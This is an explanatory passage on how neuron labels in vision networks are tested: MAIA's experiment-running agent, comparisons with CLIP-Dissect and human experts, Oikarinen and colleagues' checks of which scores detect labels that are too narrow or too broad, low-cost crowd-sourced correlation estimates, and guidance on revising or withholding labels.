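A fixed test can show that a label is wrong, but it doesn't produce a better one. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduced MAIA, which alternates between proposing labels and testing them. MAIA is a vision-language model (GPT-4V in the original version) that writes short programs to experiment on a unit. It can collect the 15 photographs that activate the unit most, generate new images from text, and edit images. If a unit seems to respond to bow ties, for example, MAIA can add one to pictures of a pet and a child, then replace it with a plain shirt and check whether the activation falls. To limit confirmation bias, it can also have a second copy of the model, which isn't given the current hypothesis, describe the image regions that activate the unit.

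The researchers compared MAIA's labels with those of MILAN and of human experts who used the same tools. For every label, a language model wrote seven descriptions of pictures that should activate the unit and seven of unrelated pictures. The researchers pooled the 42 descriptions written for the three labels of each unit. For each label, another copy of the language model then picked the seven descriptions that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.

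Pooling can reveal an incomplete label. Suppose a unit responds to trains and dogs, but one source labels it "trains". If another source's label added a dog to the pool, the language model may pick it as a picture unrelated to trains, and the unit will fire on it. The test misses the omission if no other source's label includes dogs.

On ResNet-152, pictures that fit MAIA's labels produced an average activation of 3.50, compared with 2.99 for MILAN's labels and 4.15 for those of experts, who labeled only a quarter of the units. The researchers also tested CLIP-Dissect, which matches words to photographs in a single pass, whereas MAIA is an agent that runs experiments. Pictures that fit CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.37, but its unrelated pictures activated the units less than MAIA's did. The gap between fitting and unrelated pictures was therefore about the same for both methods (2.23 and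 2.17), so CLIP-Dissect did about as well as MAIA on this network.

The averages also hide large differences between layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, pictures that fit MAIA's labels had an average activation of 7.10, compared with 1.74 for unrelated ones. In the first block, the labels predicted almost nothing about activation. The averages there were 0.78 and 0.69 for MAIA's labels, and the experts' labels did worse, with 0.46 for fitting pictures and 0.64 for unrelated ones.

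Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial units from an object detector so that they would know the correct label for each. Some units respond to one thing, some to either of two things, and some to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the closer description. They preferred MAIA's to MILAN's 73 percent of the time, the experts' to MILAN's 83 percent, and MAIA's to the experts' 53 percent. These percentages don't measure how often each source was right. The researchers report that MAIA needs supervision because it sometimes favors its first idea or draws conclusions from too few pictures, and its editing tool may fail to remove an object.

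### Scores that miss a bad label

CoSy's scores and the activation rate start from pictures that fit the label, so they can't show what else activates the unit. In the invented example, "long brown fur on a spaniel" could score at least as well as "long brown fur", even if it fits only ten of the 100 active photographs.

Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scores for this kind of blindness, using units from vision and language models. They began with the best label for each unit and the list of inputs that it fits. To imitate a label that is too narrow, they removed a random half of the inputs from the list. To imitate one that is too broad, they added random inputs until the list was twice as long. A reliable score should fall in both cases. They counted a fall of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, and required it for over 90 percent of units. Some of the results were:

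| Score | Fell when the label was too narrow | Fell when the label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% of units | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 53% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |

Only five scores passed: F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve. The others failed mainly because most units fire rarely. In the invented example, accuracy is the share of the 10,000 photographs for which the label correctly predicts whether the unit fires. "Dog" scores 91.6 percent and "long brown fur" scores 99.2 percent, but a label that fits none of the photographs scores 99 percent.

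The mean activation difference fails for a similar reason. Suppose the unit's activation is 10 on 100 of the 10,000 photographs and 0 on the rest. A perfect label has a difference of 10. Now suppose a label fits only 50 of the 100 active photographs. The average activation is 10 on those 50 and about 0.05 on the other 9,950, so the difference is about 9.95, almost the same as for the perfect label.

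The choice of test inputs can make even a good score unreliable. To save money, many researchers take half of the inputs from the strongest activations and half at random. Suppose 25 strongly activating photographs all show dogs with long brown fur. Another 25 chosen at random would include about two dogs, so "dog" would have a precision of about 92 percent in this sample instead of 9 percent. Correlation passes the checks on all inputs but fails on such a sample. The practice continues in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which bases a description on up to five top examples, then calculates F1 on other activating examples and random inputs.

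Passing these checks is a minimum requirement. The checks add or remove inputs at random, which doesn't happen with real labels, though replacing the random additions with real broader categories, such as "animal" for "dog", gave nearly the same results. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each score separated correct from incorrect labels for units with known roles. Correlation did best (0.88 out of 1). Precision (0.80) scored almost as high as F1 (0.81), probably because most of the incorrect labels named something entirely different. The scores that fail the checks do the most harm when the choice is between a label and a slightly broader or narrower one.

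The researchers suggest combining two tests, neither of which requires anyone to look at all 10,000 photographs. One uses images from a text-to-image model to estimate precision. In the other, people estimate recall by checking whether the label fits real images that activate the unit.

### Testing labels over the whole range

A direct test of correlation needs someone to judge whether the label fits each image, including images that activate the unit little or not at all. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that judging all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs would cost about $600 per label. Mistakes are an even bigger problem than cost, because online raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time. In the invented case, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 104 of the 120 photographs that show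 long brown fur, but would also wrongly mark about 1,284 that don't.

The researchers reduced the cost to 72 cents per label. They had people judge only 90 photographs per label, mostly those likely to affect the correlation, and corrected for the uneven sampling. Two people judged each photograph, and the researchers used a formula to combine their answers with the known error rate and a prior estimate of whether the label fit. They tested five labeling systems on 100 random units from each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

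The average correlations were low. Linear Explanations, which chooses the label that best predicts activations over the whole range, averaged 0.19, CLIP-Dissect 0.16, and INVERT, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect about 0.12 each. For comparison, "dog" has a correlation of 0.25 in the invented case and "long brown fur" 0.63. Real activations vary in strength, which a yes-or-no label can't match, and rating errors lower the scores further. Even so, the typical label in this study predicted little of what its unit did. Linear Explanations relies on the image-matching model SigLIP, which also supplied the prior in half of the analyses, but it came first without that prior too.

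MAIA's experiments did not give it an advantage here. The researchers suggest that systems built on language models focus on the strongest activations, write labels too specific for the weaker ones, and vary more in quality from unit to unit. MAIA was also expensive, at about $65 for 100 units of one network and $116 for 100 of the other. *AnyBottle* (2026) avoids most of this cost by first selecting the few features a classifier needs and running MAIA-style experiments only on those.

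### When to revise, split or withhold a label

Precision and recall show which kind of correction a label needs. If recall is high and precision is low, as for "dog", the label is too broad, and photographs that fit it but don't activate the unit may reveal a missing condition. For example, a unit that activates only for flying birds won't activate for most photographs that fit "bird". The same pattern appears when the label names something that merely accompanies what activates the unit.

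If precision is high and recall is low, the researcher can learn the most from the active photographs that the label doesn't fit. "Long brown fur" misses 30 active photographs. If these show shaggy brown rugs, the researcher can widen the label to cover long brown fibers of any kind. If 25 of them show wicker baskets, a second label makes more sense. Suppose "wicker" fits 40 photographs in total, none of which show long brown fur. The two labels together then fit 160 photographs, of which 95 are active, so recall rises from 70 to 95 percent and precision barely changes, at about 59 percent.

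Giving each of the remaining five active photographs its own label would raise recall to 100 percent without explaining what the unit responds to. A new label should therefore also improve the score on images that the researcher did not use to find it. *NeuronScope* applies a version of this rule to language models. It revises its descriptions according to how well they match the neuron's activations, and criticizes systems that write one description in a single pass and never check it.

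Sometimes a single label explains responses that seemed unrelated. Unit 406 in InceptionV1's mixed4a layer looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Dataset examples showed the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so *Curve Detectors* describes it as a detector for tilted circles, a label that covers all three angles.

Some units should stay unlabeled. If a unit's strongest activations are barely above its median, there is little for a label to predict. If every candidate label fails on new images, even the best one is wrong, and others may rely on it if it is published. A unit may also respond consistently to a pattern that has no name, such as an exact arrangement of lines. A set of pictures from across the activation range then describes the unit better than the closest word.
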